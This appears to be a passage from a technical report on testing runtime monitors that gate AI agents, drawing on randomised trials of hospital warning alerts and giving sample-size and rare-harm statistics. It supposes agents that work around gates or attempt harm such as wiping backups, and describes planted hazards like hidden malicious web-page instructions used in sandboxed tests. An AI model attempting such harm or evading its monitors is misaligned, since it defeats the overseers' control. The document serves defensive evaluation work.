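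In silent operation, the monitor scores live runs and records its alarms, but the gate does not act on them. This reveals the base rate and the number of alarms on real work, without the distortions that a gate causes in the log. It does not show how the agent or its users would respond to an alarm. It also prevents no harm, so it is acceptable only where the operator would have run the agent without this gate anyway.

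The strongest design is randomised deployment, in which the software switches the gate on for a random half of real runs and leaves it off or silent for the rest. The difference in outcomes then reflects everything the gate changes, including the agent's workarounds and the users' habits. If people learn from the alarms and behave differently in later runs without the gate, the two halves become more alike and the test underestimates the effect. The operator can avoid this by randomising by user or customer instead of by run, but then needs more runs.

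Switching a gate on for everyone and comparing the results with last month's is much easier, but other things change in a month. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) make this point about hospital warning scores in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*. Most earlier studies compared outcomes before and after a score was introduced, and other events at the same time may have strongly affected the results. Bonnici and colleagues instead planned a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups switch to the new system at different, usually random, times until all of them have it. During the rollout, some groups have the system while others don't.

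### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a gate rescues 10% of all tasks and spoils 6%, for a gain of 4 percentage points. In a paired test, only the tasks whose outcome changes carry information. If $u$ is the share rescued and $v$ the share spoiled, the number of tasks needed is about

$$n = \frac{\bigl(1.96\sqrt{u+v} + 0.84\sqrt{u+v-(u-v)^2}\bigr)^2}{(u-v)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. With $u = 0.10$ and $v = 0.06$, the test needs about 780 tasks, each run twice. Detecting a 2-point gain with the same share of changed outcomes would take about 3,100 tasks.

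A pilot with 50 tasks, such as the one by Vasudev and colleagues, could hardly detect this gate's effect. About eight outcomes would change, and the result would be statistically significant only if all eight were rescues.

Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 54% takes about 4,900 runs without pairing (2,450 in each group), compared with 1,560 for the paired test. Pairing helps because most tasks have the same outcome in both runs. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving every task, half the outcomes would change by chance, and the paired test would also need about 2,450 tasks.

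Randomising customers instead of runs increases the required number of runs again. Suppose each customer contributes 100 runs, and outcomes within a customer have a correlation of 0.05. The required number then rises by a factor of $1 + 99 \times 0.05$, or about 6, to roughly 14,500 runs per group.

An operator can reduce the number of runs needed by randomising each run at its first alarm. The gate has not acted before then, so runs without an alarm only add noise. Suppose 20% of runs have an alarm, and the gate raises the success rate in those runs from 30% to 50%. The overall gain is still 4 percentage points, but detecting it takes only about 180 runs with an alarm, or 900 runs in all. This method misses any effect of the gate's presence alone, such as users writing more careful instructions because they know it is there.

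### Kidney alerts that changed nothing

Hospitals have tested alarms in this way on tens of thousands of patients. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) studied a pop-up that told doctors a patient's kidneys were failing. The condition often goes unnoticed, and many hospitals had already introduced such alerts. When a patient at one of six US hospitals met the criteria, the software randomly showed or withheld the alert.

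The alert was almost never wrong, because its trigger was the standard definition of the disease, a rise in blood creatinine. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients did not have the disease, because of laboratory errors. The trial therefore came close to isolating the effect of an alarm from the quality of detection.

Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with a visible alert got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those with a silent one. The researchers had planned for a relative reduction of 20%, but the result rules out a reduction of more than about 7%. Doctors noticed the visible alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of these patients, compared with 34.8% of those with silent alerts, and recorded the diagnosis for 70%, compared with 63%.

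The average hid a possible harm at the two hospitals that did not train doctors, where 15.6% of patients with visible alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those with silent ones. Wilson and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation but do not rule it out, because they grouped the hospitals this way only after seeing the data and only 765 patients were involved. None of the other explanations they tested, including too much fluid and alert fatigue, accounted for the higher death rate. The safety board's checks during the trial did not look at these hospitals separately. An operator whose gate serves many customers could miss a similar problem by looking only at the overall result.

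Other trials of kidney alerts also found little benefit. An earlier trial with about 2,400 patients, described in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, found no difference in outcomes. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a set of recommended measures in 2,208 patients. Care changed, but outcomes did not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 studies and found no link between alerts and lower mortality, but the injury got worse less often with alerts.

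### Warnings that may have saved lives

Trials of two other warning systems had better results. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested CONCERN in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. Nurses who worry about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes, and CONCERN uses these patterns to predict whether the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. It shows the risk as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the adjusted risk of death was 36% lower in units that showed it, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more frequent.

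The main analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so it excluded patients who died in intensive care after an unexpected transfer there. The icon led to more of these transfers, so some of the apparent reduction in deaths may come from this exclusion. The raw death rates, 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, also exaggerate the effect, because 12 of the 21 intensive care units were in the group without the icon. The 36% estimate adjusts for that imbalance.

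*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a much simpler sepsis monitor, which raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. In this stepped-wedge trial, 45 wards in Saudi Arabia began with silent alerts and switched to visible ones at randomly assigned times. Among 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts.

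The raw death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without, according to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises medical trials. In a stepped-wedge trial, more of the later patients are in the group with alerts, and this trial continued into the COVID-19 pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the other group. An adjustment is clearly necessary, but the whole benefit depends on that adjustment being correct. Patients in the visible-alert group were also more likely to start dialysis and to catch a bowel infection linked to antibiotics.

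### Why the results differed

Detection accuracy doesn't explain which alerts helped. The kidney alert was almost always correct but did not help, while a sepsis rule based on three yes-or-no signs apparently did. CONCERN had an average AUROC of about 0.95 on past patients, but the hospitals could not have known from that figure alone whether showing the icon would save lives.

A more likely reason is what staff could do after an alert. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, and doctors in the 2021 trial learned how the alert worked but got no advice on how to respond. Staff in the sepsis trial did receive training in how to respond, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Timing may matter too, since the kidney alert appeared after the injury had begun, while CONCERN is designed to warn staff before a patient deteriorates.

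A later kidney trial supports the first explanation. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) tested alerts for more than 5,000 patients taking drugs that can damage the kidneys, which gave doctors something specific to stop. Doctors stopped the drugs more often, and one subgroup had better outcomes, as Zoler reported in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*. A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence, though, and the trials differ in too many ways to settle the question.

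*For Whom the Bell Tolls* also reanalyses the first kidney trial and lists older patients, women and people with lower initial creatinine as those the alert was most likely to help. A randomised trial allows this analysis because it includes similar patients with and without alerts. An operator could use a randomised test of a gate in the same way to learn which alarms are worth acting on.

### Harms too rare to count

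These trials could measure deaths because a few patients in every hundred, or at least in every thousand, died. The worst things an agent might do, such as wiping a company's backups, should be far rarer than that. Suppose an operator completes $N$ runs with the gate on and sees no such event. If the true rate were $q$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-q)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

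$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

A thousand clean runs show only that the event rate is probably below 0.3%. The operator needs 300,000 clean runs to show that it is below one in 100,000, and a single event in those runs would raise the bound to 1.6 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that future runs will be like the tested ones, so the bound does not apply to an attacker who looks for a weakness.

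Proving that the gate reduces severe harm is even harder. If one ungated run in 10,000 causes severe harm and the gate prevents half of these cases, a randomised test needs about 470,000 runs in each group. About 47 runs in the ungated group would cause severe harm, so no responsible operator would run this test.

Planted tests are the usual way around this. The testers create the dangerous situation on purpose, for example by hiding a malicious instruction in a web page or leaving a fake password where the agent will find it, and they run the agent in a sandbox. The rate of harm in real use can then be broken into parts:

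$$\text{harm rate} = P(\text{hazard}) \times P(\text{agent attempts harm} \mid \text{hazard}) \times P(\text{gate fails} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

If one run in 1,000 contains the hazard, the agent attempts the harmful action in 2% of those runs, and the gate fails to stop 5% of the attempts, then one run in a million is harmful. Confirming that rate from ordinary runs would take 3 million runs without harm. If testers plant the hazard, a few hundred attempts are enough to estimate the gate's failure rate. If the gate stops all 300 of 300 attempts, its failure rate is probably below 1%.

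The saving comes from assumptions, and the operator should write them down so that others can challenge them. Planted tests can't measure how often the hazard occurs in real use. The planted hazards also have to resemble real ones, and the agent must behave as it would outside a test. If each of the three factors could be a third of its true value, the true rate could be 27 times the estimate. The formula also omits any danger that nobody thought of.

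The share of planted hazards also has to match real use for the results to show the monitor's real safety gain or availability cost. Dario and colleagues repeated their runway test with damaged images. With the strongest noise, the model made an error in 81.6% of images. The monitor for image appearance caught all of these errors by rejecting every image, which gave it a safety gain of 0.816. If one image in 1,000 were this noisy, these cases would add about 0.0008 to the overall safety gain and 0.0002 to the availability cost.

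### Offline scores as a filter

Closed-loop tests take a lot of resources, which is the best argument for keeping offline scores. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* compared a new hospital warning score with three older ones, using records of 1,769,461 past admissions. No hospital could run randomised trials of every candidate on that scale. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a stepped-wedge trial of a single system at several hospitals.

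Screening monitors on recorded runs reduces the number of new runs needed to test them as gates. With 20 candidate monitors and 780 tasks, paired tests of every gate would take about 16,400 runs, including one shared set without a gate. If the developer tests only the three monitors that score best on recorded runs, the total is about 3,100.

This filter works best for gates that block single actions. A gate can't block an action that its monitor doesn't flag, so a monitor that catches only 10% of harmful actions on recorded runs is unlikely to prevent much more than that in use. The developer should compare the monitors at a false positive rate that is acceptable for the gate, not by their full AUROC. The filter is less reliable for gates meant to rescue failing runs, because the monitor that best predicts failure may not be the best at finding runs that an intervention can save.
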